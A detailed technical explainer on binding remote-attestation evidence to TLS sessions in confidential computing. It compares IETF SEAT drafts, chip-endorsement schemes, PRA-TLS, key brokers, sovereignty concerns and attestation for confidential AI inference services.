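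With exported authenticators, the client can ask for new evidence at any time without reconnecting. The new nonce produces a new exported value, so Halden can't answer with Monday's evidence. If the client asks every ten minutes, a change can go unnoticed for up to ten minutes, and records sent in that time may be lost. More frequent checks shorten the gap but add load. With 2,500 open connections, checking each one every ten minutes requires about four pieces of evidence a second. At 39 milliseconds each, this uses about 16 percent of the host's capacity to produce evidence.

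A repeated check reveals only what has been measured. The platform's hash of the virtual machine at startup stays the same if an intruder later exploits a bug in the running program. To detect new software, the hospital needs a system that adds each component it loads to a cumulative measurement. Even without such a system, repeating the check can help, because the verifier may now have information about a flaw in firmware it accepted on Monday.

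Repeating the attestation also doesn't show that the session's secrets exist only in the TEE. The exporter secret stays the same for the whole connection. If an intruder copies it and the traffic keys on Tuesday, Halden's TEE still answers Wednesday's attestation request correctly, and the intruder can keep reading the traffic. A new connection, with new Diffie-Hellman secrets, would shut the intruder out unless they still had access to the TEE.

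Designs that attest inside the handshake need something extra for long sessions. Sheffer and colleagues, whose early-attestation draft is the successor to the withdrawn one, can use an existing TLS feature to obtain new evidence from a client. TLS has no such feature for servers, which is the case that matters to the hospital. They list three options:

- carry the evidence in a proposed message for renewing keys, although renewing keys and attesting a machine serve different purposes;
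- carry it in a proposed message for updating certificates;
- open a new connection, if possible before closing the old one.

Reconnecting is described as a workaround until the working group chooses one of three options. Two of them would put evidence inside the handshake and again after it, so critics call the draft a hybrid.

### The SEAT working group and its charter

The dispute between these designs takes place in the SEAT working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), chaired by Nancy Cam-Winget and Yaroslav Rosomakho. According to the IETF announcement of its charter, the group may define TLS extensions but may not add, remove or modify TLS messages or change the key schedule. Its protocol must allow fresh evidence for each connection and must not weaken ordinary TLS. The charter commits the group to engage with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification,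 but does not require a proof before publication.

Exported authenticators fit these limits easily, since RFC 9261 already defines them and they do not change the handshake. The SEAT draft replaced an earlier version, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Fossati, Sardar and colleagues, 2025), which had the same six authors.

The first revision of the early-attestation draft, dated 9 January 2026, added an Attestation message after CertificateVerify and extended the key schedule. That evening, California time, Rescorla (2026), the editor of the TLS 1.3 standard, wrote in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that the draft "plainly violates" the charter, and that he had no opinion about its security. He explained that the charter was meant to keep the group's work separate from TLS itself, which meant using only extensions and exporters.

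In *Early Attestation is Broken*, Sardar (2026) objected to procedure as well as scope. He wrote that within hours of appearing, the early draft had received two-thirds of the time at an upcoming meeting, while his request to present the post-handshake draft was refused. The early draft's document history confirms that Rosomakho added it to the agenda on the day its authors posted it, but doesn't show why or what happened to Sardar's request.

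Sheffer and colleagues changed the design in March. They moved the evidence into an extension of the Certificate message and separated the binding value from the key schedule, in order to meet the charter. The binding value now works like this, with output lengths left out:

```
base          = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello ... ServerHello))
binding value = HKDF-Expand-Label(base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key))
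```

HKDF-Expand-Label is the TLS function that derives one value from another for a named purpose. Here it starts from a string of zeros, so all its inputs are public, but they include both sides' key shares and random numbers.

Few participants seem to have followed this closely. According to the minutes of the IETF's March *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 7 people had read the latest revision of the early-attestation draft and 19 had not. The authors were asked not to answer.

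### Does the binding value need a secret?

The critics' main technical objection is that without a shared secret it can't stop a relay. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite the TLS+RA paper by Weinhold and colleagues in support. Four of that paper's co-authors, Sheffer, Mihalcea, Deshpande and Fossati, also wrote the early-attestation draft with one other person. The published ProVerif analysis covers seven binding values, but not the new one.

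Sheffer and colleagues replied in August, in a new section on relay resistance. They argue that to stop a relay, the value in the evidence must be unique to the connection but need not be secret. They call this two-sided uniqueness. Each side contributes fresh random numbers and key-exchange material, so even a hostile side can't reproduce an earlier transcript. An eavesdropper can copy the two hello messages but can't complete a connection with them, because it lacks the private Diffie-Hellman values. They conclude that the transcript and the exporter protect equally well against relays.

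For the relay in the example, they are right, because the key shares differ between the two sessions and so do the binding values.

The reply is weaker when the TLS software runs outside the TEE, which the draft permits. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised host could then use the TEE as a signing oracle, a service that signs whatever it receives. They require the TEE to check that the binding value includes the public key matching its private key. This check stops a computer with a different key, but not a host that has the TEE sign both the binding value and the handshake, or an attacker who has copied the key and can send requests to the TEE. An exporter wouldn't stop them either, because whoever runs the TLS software also knows the exporter secret.

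Both proposals therefore depend on TLS running inside the TEE and on nobody else being able to request evidence. The exporter still has the same practical advantage as the secret in TLS+RA's linking hash, because software that only observes the handshake can't compute it. Sheffer and colleagues present the openness of their own value as a convenience, because existing TLS libraries already let applications read the two hello messages. For a hospital reviewing Halden's software, that openness means a mistake could matter in more of the code.

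### Who should do the checking?

Sheffer and colleagues favor attesting inside the handshake, arguing that application code, which would otherwise handle attestation, tends to be less secure than widely shared infrastructure. They also argue that if TLS handles attestation, each side knows the other's identity and state as soon as the connection exists. This addresses the most awkward drawback of attesting after the handshake, which is that the connection already works before attestation has been verified.

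Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues ask what a hybrid provides that post-handshake attestation alone can't. They argue that most uses need repeated checks anyway, and that a client that needs only one check can do it immediately after the handshake. One answer is that the library enforces the check, but a ProVerif comparison of the two protocols wouldn't show this because enforcement isn't a property of the messages. A post-handshake library could also enforce it by refusing to send application data until the check succeeds, though developers would have to build that and the application would still have to supply the policy.

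The critics also object to slow signing inside the handshake, because an attacker can exploit the delay. Attesting there lets anyone who connects read details of the server's platform. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues let the server authenticate the client first and send evidence only to clients it knows. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and suggest that the server present a verifier's result that reveals only selected details. That protects the server's privacy, but it uses the passport model, in which the client usually doesn't get fresh evidence.

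The two sides of the dispute overlap heavily. Sardar, the leading critic of early attestation, is the first author of the post-handshake draft, so he has an interest in the outcome. But Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Reddy co-wrote both drafts. An appendix to the post-handshake draft describes the older intra-handshake proposal, written partly by the same people, as vulnerable to diversion and relay attacks.

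Some of the claims on both sides go beyond the analysis. In slides for the March meeting, Sardar and his co-author Reddy (cited by their first names, as Usama and Tiru, 2026) call post-handshake attestation a "simple, clean, and secure solution", but its formal analysis was still unfinished four months later. Sheffer and colleagues are similarly confident about relays, yet note elsewhere in their draft that formal validation is still required.

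### The withdrawal and the state of the drafts

The older proposal, draft-fossati-tls-attestation, was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026, two days after SEAT met in Vienna and six days after the Confidential Computing Consortium declared its own implementation vulnerable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues record the withdrawal in their disclosure timeline and thank the authors for protecting users, but the timeline doesn't include their reasons. The withdrawn text was open to attack and already obsolete, because several of its authors had been working since January on the successor, which remained active.

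The critics' document, draft-intra-handshake-fail, is an individual submission. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, and doing so doesn't make it an IETF position. Its recommendation that developers "MUST urgently move to post-handshake attestation" uses the capitalised wording of standards but doesn't have their authority. In late October 2026, the draft wasn't among the documents on the page of the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group.

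Before its November 2026 meeting, SEAT had adopted only one document, the draft on security goals and use cases by Mihalcea and colleagues. The post-handshake and early-attestation drafts were still individual submissions, with new revisions dated 19 and 20 September. SEAT's page also listed proposals for an overall architecture, for choosing between protocols, and for connections that pass through proxies. Another listed draft, *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026), collects participants' opinions in the hope of reaching consensus. The messages, labels and binding values of either protocol may still change after a vendor implements it.

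## Tying evidence to a known operator or machine

A session can be bound to its evidence as strongly as possible and still end at the wrong machine. If an attacker diverts the hospital's connection to another genuine TEE running the approved program, the evidence matches the session because both belong to that TEE. The client also needs to check which machine it has reached or who runs it. The chip can't supply that information, so the hospital has to trust someone else to provide it.

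### A certificate for the name

The simplest remedy is to keep using the ordinary certificate alongside the evidence. The hospital's client checks that a certification authority has certified the server's key for halden.example, and separately checks that the evidence belongs to the same session. In the endpoint-substitution model, an attacker who rents an accepted machine then also needs Halden's service identity.

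The certificate shows that the other end can use a key certified for Halden's name. To rely on it, the hospital has to trust Halden to keep the key safe. It also has to trust every certification authority its client accepts, because any of them could certify another key for the same name. An authority usually checks that an applicant controls a name by requesting a certain value from its web address or DNS records. A cloud operator that carries all the traffic for halden.example might answer that request itself and obtain a valid certificate without using Halden's key. Halden could notice the extra certificate in public logs, but only after it was issued.

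Halden can install the certificate on any of its machines, so the certificate is just as valid on a machine in a country that the hospital's contract excludes.

### A list of permitted chips

A client can be stricter and accept only certain processors. *TEE Anchor* points out that all the major platforms have an identifier unique to each processor, and calls it the Chip ID:

| Platform | Identifier | Where the client finds it |
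|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | PPID | In the certificate that Intel issues for the platform's key |
| AMD SEV-SNP | CHIP_ID | In the evidence |
| Arm CCA | cca-platform-instance-id | In the platform's part of the evidence |

The hospital's client could store the identifiers of the 20 machines in the earlier example and refuse every other machine. A list of attestation keys would also work, but those keys change whenever the platform's trusted components are updated, so someone would have to reissue the list each time.

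Getting an authentic list to the client is difficult. If the client downloads it from the server it is about to check, an attacker's server can send a list that includes its own chip. Someone the client already trusts must therefore sign the list, and the signer must know which chips belong on it. Halden can request evidence from each of its virtual machines and read the identifier there. But when a virtual machine restarts on a different host, the client will refuse the real service until it receives a new list. The cloud operator always knows which hosts it owns, but the hospital would prefer not to rely on it.

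*TEE Anchor* compares several schemes that solve this in different ways:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a cloud provider registered with it | Which provider the signing key belongs to |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | That this owner claims the machine |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | That the TEE is on one of the provider's machines |
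| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Where members have verified the machine to be |

AMD's scheme works only on AMD machines and Intel's only on Intel machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has the strongest procedure for establishing location, since its members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags to it. These steps make each new entry expensive. Data Center Execution Assurance reportedly needs about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a hardware TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM.

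A virtual TPM is software that somebody runs. Sardar (2025) asked in a presentation who owns the secret from which Microsoft Azure derives a virtual TPM's main key, and who signs that key. If the cloud operator does both, the virtual TPM adds a step to the check but no evidence independent of the operator.

### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, which Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany proposed in September 2026, turns the list of chips into a set of certificates. Any organisation can act as the certification authority for its own machines. Suppose that Halden's cloud operator does so, and that one of its Intel machines has the identifier 5521. The operator registers the machine once:

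1. An administrator obtains the machine's certificate from Intel and checks that it leads back to Intel's root key.
2. The administrator reads the identifier, 5521, from that certificate.
3. The operator issues a certificate that contains 5521 and the type of TEE, signed with a key that leads back to the operator's own root key.
4. The operator publishes the certificate, for example next to its list of revoked ones.

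When the hospital connects to Halden, its client or its verifier does the following:

1. It appraises the evidence as usual and stops if any check fails.
2. It takes the identifier from the verified evidence, or from the hardware maker's certificate.
3. It checks that the operator's certificate leads back to the operator's root key and, if it has a current revocation list, that the operator hasn't withdrawn the certificate.
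4. It compares the two identifiers and the type of TEE.

An attacker with their own machine, say 9034, can download the operator's public certificate for 5521. But the attacker's evidence leads to 9034, so the comparison fails. It fails even if the attacker has extracted their machine's attestation key and can forge evidence, because Intel's certificate ties that key to 9034.

On AMD machines, this last defence works only if the verifier takes the identifier from AMD's certificate for the chip's key, which the attacker can't change. The evidence has its own CHIP_ID field, but someone who can forge the evidence can write 5521 there. The comparison also needs the identifier to be present, and Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues found that such fields were typically null.

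The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the hardware maker, which helps when it discovers a compromise or sells an old machine. A sold machine keeps producing genuine evidence, so the hospital is protected only if the operator revokes the certificate and the client checks the revocation list. That check is optional in the prototype.

Sakurai measured the prototype by repeating each operation at least 200 times. On Intel TDX, the extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36 percent of the time for verifying the evidence. It added 5.5 milliseconds on SGX, where it was 4.5 percent of the verification time because a remote Microsoft service did the rest of the verification. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The figures for Arm come from an emulator. None of the figures includes the time to produce the evidence, and only the SGX measurement includes communication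 with a remote service, so the extra check would be a smaller share of a complete attestation.

#### What the endorsement covers

The certificate proves that an organisation has claimed a chip, but users have to trust the organisation's claim that the chip is in a guarded building, where nobody can attach a device to its memory. TEE Anchor excludes from its threat model attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines.

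How many machines the check excludes also depends on which organisation signs for them. If Halden owns its machines and signs for them, the client accepts 20 chips. If the cloud operator signs, the client accepts all 40,000 of the operator's machines, including those it rents to strangers. An attacker who rents one can't take it apart, but can install Halden's published program with their own settings file. In a public cloud, even Halden's list of 20 may admit other customers' virtual machines, because several customers may share a processor and therefore an identifier.

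*TEE Anchor* claims to mitigate both attacks on attested TLS. It argues that a machine with the approved measurement is equally trustworthy wherever it is, unless somebody can physically attack it, so ruling out machines open to physical attack removes the threat of diversion. This argument ignores the attacker's settings file and customers who care about location for legal reasons.

It argues that a relay attacker needs a private key from inside the TEE, and that stealing one requires physical access. The argument excludes bugs in the protected software and doesn't cover copies of the key on brokers, backups and load balancers. The endorsement makes one kind of key theft less likely, but evidence relayed from Halden's real server still passes this check and any other check on the chip.

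### PRA-TLS

PRA-TLS, from October 2026, addresses the narrower problem of whether two pieces of evidence come from the same machine. It concerns TEEs that protect only part of a program, where an ordinary application outside the enclave calls the protected code and passes data in and out. Attestation normally covers only the enclave, so a tampered application could call a genuine enclave, change its inputs and read its outputs.

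In PRA-TLS, the attested machine opens the connection. Suppose a program at Halden connects to the hospital's record server to fetch records, and the server must decide whether to send them. The machine has a TPM and a small background program, the Attester Daemon, which measures the application. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Halden's enclave starts a TLS connection. The random number in the hospital server's reply serves as the nonce.
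2. The enclave asks the daemon for evidence about the application. It can't contact the daemon directly, so the request passes through the untrusted application.
3. The daemon has the TPM sign the nonce together with the hashes of the firmware, boot loader, Linux kernel and the daemon itself. The daemon also measures the application's code and hashes the result with the nonce.
4. A second enclave, which belongs to the daemon, encrypts the nonce with a sealing key. SGX derives this key from the processor and the enclave's signer, so two enclaves with the same signer get the same key on one machine and different keys on different machines.
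5. The application passes everything back to Halden's enclave, which encrypts the nonce with its own sealing key and compares the results.
6. If they match, the enclave puts all the evidence in an RA-TLS certificate and sends it to the hospital's server. The server compares the measurements with its reference values and checks the TPM's signature with a public key that it stored in advance.

A tampered application might forward the request to a second, clean machine and return that machine's evidence. In a toy version of step 4, encryption adds the sealing key to the nonce and takes the remainder after division by 9,973. The nonce is 7315:

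| Machine | Sealing key | Encrypted nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's, with the tampered application | 4128 | 1470 |
| The clean one | 6051 | 3393 |

Halden's enclave expects 1470 and receives 3393, so it refuses the evidence.

This shows only that the two enclaves share a machine. The server identifies that machine by the TPM key it has stored, which somebody must have matched to the right TPM beforehand, as with an entry on a list of chips. The comparison also depends on who can call the daemon's enclave. The encrypted nonce contains nothing about the application, so a tampered application that could call that enclave could obtain 1470 locally and fetch the remaining evidence from the clean machine. PRA-TLS uses the operating system's access controls to reserve the TPM for the daemon, and it seems to need the same restriction for the daemon's enclave.

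*PRA-TLS* reports a formal analysis with Tamarin, which, like ProVerif, searches for attacks on a symbolic model. Attacks using replayed, altered, forged or relayed evidence all failed. But the model assumes the TLS channel is already secure, so it can't show whether the evidence belongs to the TLS session. The model also leaves out the enclave's own attestation, on the grounds that earlier research has formally analysed RA-TLS. For this, the paper cites work by Sardar, Niemi and colleagues whose title includes "Vulnerabilities in Intel's RA-TLS Protocol".

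The prototype took a median of 1,301 milliseconds to connect, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary TLS handshake on the same Intel server. Generating a new RSA key pair took about 171 milliseconds, most of which a different type of key could avoid. Most of the remaining second or so went to producing evidence, but the measurements don't separate the TPM's time from that of the other steps. They also don't include plain RA-TLS, so it is unknown how much time is added by attesting the application on top of the enclave.

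With PRA-TLS, the hospital has to trust much more software than with SGX alone, including the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's access controls. SGX was meant to protect enclaves from this software. Measuring this software at startup shows which version is running, but PRA-TLS assumes that nobody compromises it afterwards. A hospital that uses a confidential virtual machine has less need for PRA-TLS, because the application already runs inside the TEE.

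### Releasing the key only to attested machines

In the remaining remedy, Halden gives its TLS authentication key to a key broker, which releases it only to machines that pass attestation. The hospital's client then connects with ordinary TLS, without checking evidence, so even an unmodified browser works.

*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the vendor Confidential AI, describes a broker of this kind for Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. Normally, a workload shows the broker an identity issued by the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that manages the machines. Confidential AI treats the control plane as hostile because it could assign a false identity or impersonate a workload, so the workload must prove which code it runs.

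In the company's example, a business licenses an expensive AI model to a customer but doesn't want the customer to copy it. The business sends the customer an encrypted copy and gives the broker the key with a release policy. The customer's confidential virtual machine attests to the broker, receives the key and decrypts the model in protected memory. The broker won't release the key to a container with a different program or different startup options. Halden could protect its TLS key in the same way, and a policy that covers startup options would also prevent some of the tricks with settings files.

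Confidential AI attests an entire Kubernetes machine when it starts, before anyone knows which containers it will run. Two workloads on that machine therefore have the same measurement, and a broker that checks only the measurement would give either one the other's secrets. The software has to add a workload identity to the report data, and it can't take that identity from an untrusted control plane.

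With a broker, the hospital learns only that the server holds Halden's key. It must trust that the broker correctly checked whether the machine is a TEE and what it runs, and that nobody has ever copied the key. The hospital also can't tell when the check happened. If researchers break a type of chip on Tuesday, a machine that received the key on Monday still has it, and Halden must replace the key and revoke the certificate. Brokers are therefore an obvious target for formal analysis. The conference talk *Security analysis of attested TLS and attested EDHOC* lists Sardar as the leader of a Confidential Computing Consortium project to verify one.

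Anjuna's shared-secret design is a variant of this remedy. It suits connections between two of Halden's machines better than connections with the hospital, whose computer probably isn't a TEE.

With a broker, Halden also doesn't have to send the chip list to every client. If the broker requires an endorsed identifier as well as the measurement, Halden only has to maintain the list in one place, but the hospital has to trust that Halden does so.

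### Whether this brings back trust in the operator

Confidential computing was meant to free customers from trusting the cloud operator, and several of these remedies rely on the operator's word. The objection has force, but it applies to the remedies unequally:

| Check | Outsider who forges evidence with a key from their own chip | Thief with Halden's TLS key and a rented machine | Hostile staff at the cloud operator |
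|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the name | Stops them, unless a broker gives them the key | Doesn't stop them | Stops them only if they can't get a certified key |
| Halden's list of its chips | Stops them | Stops them, unless they share a chip with Halden | Doesn't stop them |
| The cloud operator's endorsement | Stops them | Stops them only if they rented elsewhere | Doesn't stop them |
| Broker, then ordinary TLS | Stops them only if the broker checks more than the measurement | Doesn't stop them | Doesn't stop them |

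The middle rows assume that the evidence is bound to the session. None of the checks reliably stops the operator's own staff.

However, a client that adds an endorsement to its existing checks gives the operator no new power. It still requires genuine hardware, the right measurement and a bound session, and now it also refuses machines that the operator hasn't claimed. If the operator lies, the hospital is no worse off than it would be without the endorsement. But a client that relies on the broker stops checking the evidence itself, so a dishonest or careless broker leaves the hospital worse off. *TEE Anchor* makes the same distinction between its own design and SPIRE, where a central server attests machines and everyone else relies on the identities it issues.

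The hospital also always had to trust whoever has the hardware. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026. They used an interposer costing under $200 to silently drop some memory writes, so the processor kept reading old data. On Intel TDX, this gave them full control of protected virtual machines and let them forge attestation. The effect on AMD was more limited. An attacker needs software control of the server and only brief physical access, and a simple software patch can't fix the problem. Intel and AMD again responded that physical access is outside their threat models.

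With an endorsement, the hospital has to trust the physical security of one named company's buildings instead of that of every accepted machine in the world. This improves protection against outsiders, but the guarantee is still weaker than advertised. The operator's software and remote administrators can't easily read the records, but someone with access to the racks might.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a similar view in its October 2025 *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*. It considers the technology useful as an additional layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises users who fear such an administrator to avoid shared infrastructure from providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware instead. Dedicated hardware would also keep strangers from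 sharing Halden's processor.

### Digital sovereignty

The trust problem is hardest for customers who want digital sovereignty, meaning control over their data and systems without depending on a foreign company or government. Suppose the hospital is in Germany, its records must stay under European control, and Halden rents machines from an American cloud operator. Can attestation make up for the operator's nationality?

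Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, doesn't think that it can do so alone. In a statement included in the working draft by Sardar and colleagues, the BSI points to remaining dependencies such as key management. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* mentions the BSI's doubts alongside the attacks on attested TLS. Even a perfect protocol wouldn't resolve these doubts, because a hospital with a flawless session binding would still depend on whoever runs the broker.

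The joint conference of German data protection authorities (DSK) had already objected to the marketing in June 2025. In *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), it noted that vendors use the term for quite different technologies, and criticised the general claim that data can stay secret even from the cloud operator.

In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, July slides proposing a research group on the subject, Sardar (2026) concludes that attackers are the only sovereign parties in confidential computing. He argues that European sovereignty is broken because customers must trust chip makers outside Europe, whose supply chains may also be open to attack, and that American sovereignty is broken because an attacker can relay a connection anywhere in the world.

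A protocol can do more about one of his two examples than the other. Session binding together with an endorsement or a list of chips largely prevents connections from going to an arbitrary machine abroad, but no remedy in this section removes the need to trust the chip maker. Every remedy that uses evidence relies on Intel's or AMD's certificates, and *TEE Anchor* notes that the maker knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. In principle, a maker could therefore sign false evidence, perhaps under pressure from its government. Nobody in this debate has shown that this has happened, but a customer who sees that government as the threat can't rule it out by checking signatures.

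The BSI has turned some of these concerns into criteria for cloud services. Its C5:2026 security catalogue, from April 2026, has new criteria on confidential computing, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it will apply to all C5 audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. According to the consultancy KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), the catalogue rates attestation as weak if the provider manages it and very strong if the customer verifies it. This supports having the hospital, or a broker it controls, appraise the evidence, rather than relying on a service that the cloud operator runs to check its own machines.

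A second catalogue, C3A, deals with sovereignty directly. According to arc42's *C3A*, its subjects include the location of data, control over the provider, dependence on suppliers and whether a service can continue if outside support stops. Evidence from a TEE is almost no help with most of these. The security company Link11 says that C3A requires a provider to be headquartered in the EU and effectively controlled by EU companies, and asks for external key management. The hospital could meet part of this by running the key broker itself. The American operator would then hold encrypted records but no key, although the broker would still rely on an American chip maker's signature when releasing a key.

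The criteria aren't binding, but a BSI official told heise online that laws or tenders could make them minimum requirements (*BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*). The European cloud association CISPE says C3A doesn't protect against US laws and cements dependence on large technology companies (heise online, *Criticism of BSI framework*).

The hospital could also buy its own machines. It could then make an authentic list of chips by reading each identifier in its own server room, and nobody else would have to vouch for the operator. Confidential computing would still protect the records from an intruder who took over the hypervisor, but the hospital would lose the convenience of renting and would still depend on Intel or AMD for the chips.

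## Data sent to confidential AI inference servers

Suppose Halden replaces its analysis program with a large language model, and a doctor at the hospital asks it to summarise a patient's last five visits. The prompt contains the notes from those visits. Halden's server needs readable text to run inference, which means using the trained model to produce an answer. As Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) points out, encryption that hides content from servers also makes it hard for them to compute on it. Backups avoid this problem because no server has to process them.

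In confidential inference, a server must still read the prompt, but the aim is for this to happen only inside a TEE. The hospital therefore depends just as much on the link between evidence and session. AI services complicate this because several computers stand between the user and the model, and the model runs on a second chip with its own evidence.

### The path of one prompt

Halden's service has a gateway that checks customers' accounts, a load balancer that picks a machine, and confidential virtual machines with graphics processors (GPUs) attached, because large models run far too slowly on ordinary processors. The doctor's prompt takes this route:

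1. The hospital's program encrypts the prompt and sends it to halden.example.
2. The gateway checks that the hospital has an account and passes the request on.
3. The load balancer chooses one of Halden's 20 machines.
4. The hypervisor on that machine hands the encrypted data to the confidential virtual machine.
5. The program in the virtual machine decrypts the prompt, which now exists in readable form for the first time since it left the hospital.
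6. The GPU driver, which runs in the same virtual machine, encrypts the data again and sends them to the GPU.
7. The GPU decrypts them, runs the model and keeps the prompt in its own memory while it works.
8. The answer returns by the same route under the same layers of encryption.

Some services split the work between several protected machines. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026) describes an orchestrator that receives the prompt and predictors that run the models. The orchestrator and each predictor that receives the prompt can read it, so Meta uses attested TLS between its own machines as well as between the phone and the orchestrator.

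### Getting past the gateway

Whether the patient's data stays private on this route depends on what happens at the gateway. Gu and colleagues describe two arrangements. In TLS passthrough, the gateway forwards the encrypted connection without opening it, and TLS ends inside the confidential virtual machine. In the other, the hospital's TLS connection ends at the gateway, but the prompt inside it is encrypted separately so that only the confidential virtual machine can decrypt it.

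| | TLS ends in the protected machine | TLS ends at the gateway, with an inner payload |
|---|---|---|
| What the gateway can read | Addresses, the server name, sizes and times | Also the account, the requested model and anything else outside the payload |
| What the evidence has to cover | The current TLS session | The key that opens the payload |
| What the client needs | A check tied to its TLS connection | A check, plus its own encryption |

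A gateway that can read requests is useful to operators because it can check a customer's access key, count usage for billing, and send requests for different models to different machines. With passthrough, software inside the TEE has to do this work, which adds code to the part of the system that can read prompts.

With an inner payload, the hospital needs the public key of a protected machine, or node. Using the toy numbers from the relay example, the node picks the secret 9, publishes 7, and obtains evidence that covers 7. The hospital checks the evidence, picks 11, and calculates the shared secret 51. It encrypts the prompt under a key derived from 51 and sends the ciphertext with its own share, 28. The gateway can read 28 and the ciphertext but can't calculate 51. If a dishonest gateway replaces 7 with its own number, that number won't match the evidence.

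In this design, the ordinary certificate for halden.example covers only the connection to the gateway, so it proves nothing about the node. A client that doesn't check the node's key would encrypt its prompt to whatever key the gateway supplied.

A node that keeps its key for a day gives the hospital weaker protection than a TLS 1.3 session does. Suppose another client sends the share 11 that afternoon, which gives the secret 75. A thief who copies the number 9 in the evening can calculate the secrets 51 and 75 and decrypt both prompts if somebody recorded them. The gateway is in a good position to record them. A service with node keys can limit the damage by renewing the keys often and destroying the old ones, or by having the node contribute a new secret to each exchange.

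### Evidence from two chips

The evidence from Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP describes the virtual machine, not the GPU. A host that controls the hardware could attach a GPU with altered firmware, or a device that imitates a GPU, and the virtual machine would send it the prompt. So the GPU needs its own attestation. NVIDIA gives each confidential GPU a signing key at manufacture that never leaves the chip, and the GPU uses this key to sign a report on its firmware and configuration.

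Someone then has to combine the two sets of evidence. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU TEE's measurements against known good values. A key broker can wait for that result before it releases secrets.

Meta has the confidential virtual machine check its own GPU instead. Meta's host fetches the expected measurements for the GPU's firmware and driver from NVIDIA in advance and passes them to the virtual machine during startup. The virtual machine obtains the GPU's signed report, validates it and compares its measurements with the expected ones. The measured software also contains a fixed list of firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres. If any check fails, the virtual machine shuts down. The host is untrusted, so passing the expected values through it is safe only if the virtual machine can verify that they came from NVIDIA.

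In Meta's design, the phone checks the CPU's evidence but not the GPU's report. The evidence includes a measurement of the server's software, which is built not to run with a GPU that fails attestation, so a matching measurement implies that the GPU passed. This inference is sound as long as the checking code has no bugs and the report comes from the GPU that will receive the prompt. The second condition is the session binding problem again, this time between the CPU and the GPU. A genuine GPU elsewhere could supply the report while a different device received the data. Meta says that the driver opens an encrypted channel to the GPU after verifying the attestation, but doesn't explain what ties the report to that channel.

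The prompt is also more exposed on the GPU than in the CPU's memory. Meta notes that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their memory or the traffic over NVLink, the connection between GPUs that share a large model. To protect this data, Meta relies partly on the chip's packaging, the high speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping NVLink. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

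Performance is no longer a strong reason to leave these protections off. In NVIDIA's own tests with a large Qwen model on Blackwell hardware, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

### What a check at startup covers

NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests. Suppose Halden follows this pattern. Its machine starts on Monday, and a broker checks the CPU and GPU evidence and releases the key that decrypts the model. The doctor sends the prompt on Thursday, three days after the check.

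Monday's check mainly serves the model owner. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties who distrust one another: the model owner, the machine operator and the data owner. One check when the machine starts is enough for the model owner, who discloses a secret only then, but the hospital discloses a secret with every prompt. Unless it receives evidence for its own session, it has to trust that Monday's check took place, that its connection ends at the machine that passed, and that nothing important has changed since.

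NVIDIA says its architecture does not cover network security or bugs in the application, and that applications must set up their own secure channels. A buyer who reads only that the service "uses attestation" could easily miss these limits.

Delay is a weak reason not to attest each session, because a client can send many prompts over one connection. If the doctor sends 30, the 6 milliseconds for an SEV-SNP report add 0.2 milliseconds per prompt, and the 39 milliseconds for TDX add 1.3, while a long answer can take several seconds. Peaks in demand are a bigger problem, because a TDX host can produce only about 25 pieces of evidence a second.

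Halden can also mix the two approaches, as Meta does, by requesting new CPU evidence for each connection and attesting the GPU at startup. The GPU check then becomes less current over time, as a broker's check does. Meta says it reboots all its virtual machines regularly.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, which also prevents Meta's servers from summarising them or suggesting replies. Private Processing sends the necessary messages to a TEE when the user asks for such a feature. The design combines an outer layer that ends at a gateway with a TLS connection that passes through it:

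1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves it runs a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. It fetches the public key of Meta's gateway from the company Fastly, so that Meta can't quietly give one user a special key.
2. The phone starts a TLS handshake, encrypts the messages again for the gateway, and sends them through a relay that Fastly operates. The relay removes the phone's network address.
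3. Meta's gateway removes the outer encryption, checks the token, chooses a confidential virtual machine and forwards the TLS messages to it.
4. A program in the virtual machine generates a new key pair, obtains evidence and returns a self-signed certificate that contains both the public key and the evidence.
5. The phone checks the certificate, finishes the handshake and sends the prompt.
6. The orchestrator decrypts the prompt and passes it to the predictors over further attested connections.

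| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Fastly, as the relay | The user's network address, and the size and time of requests |
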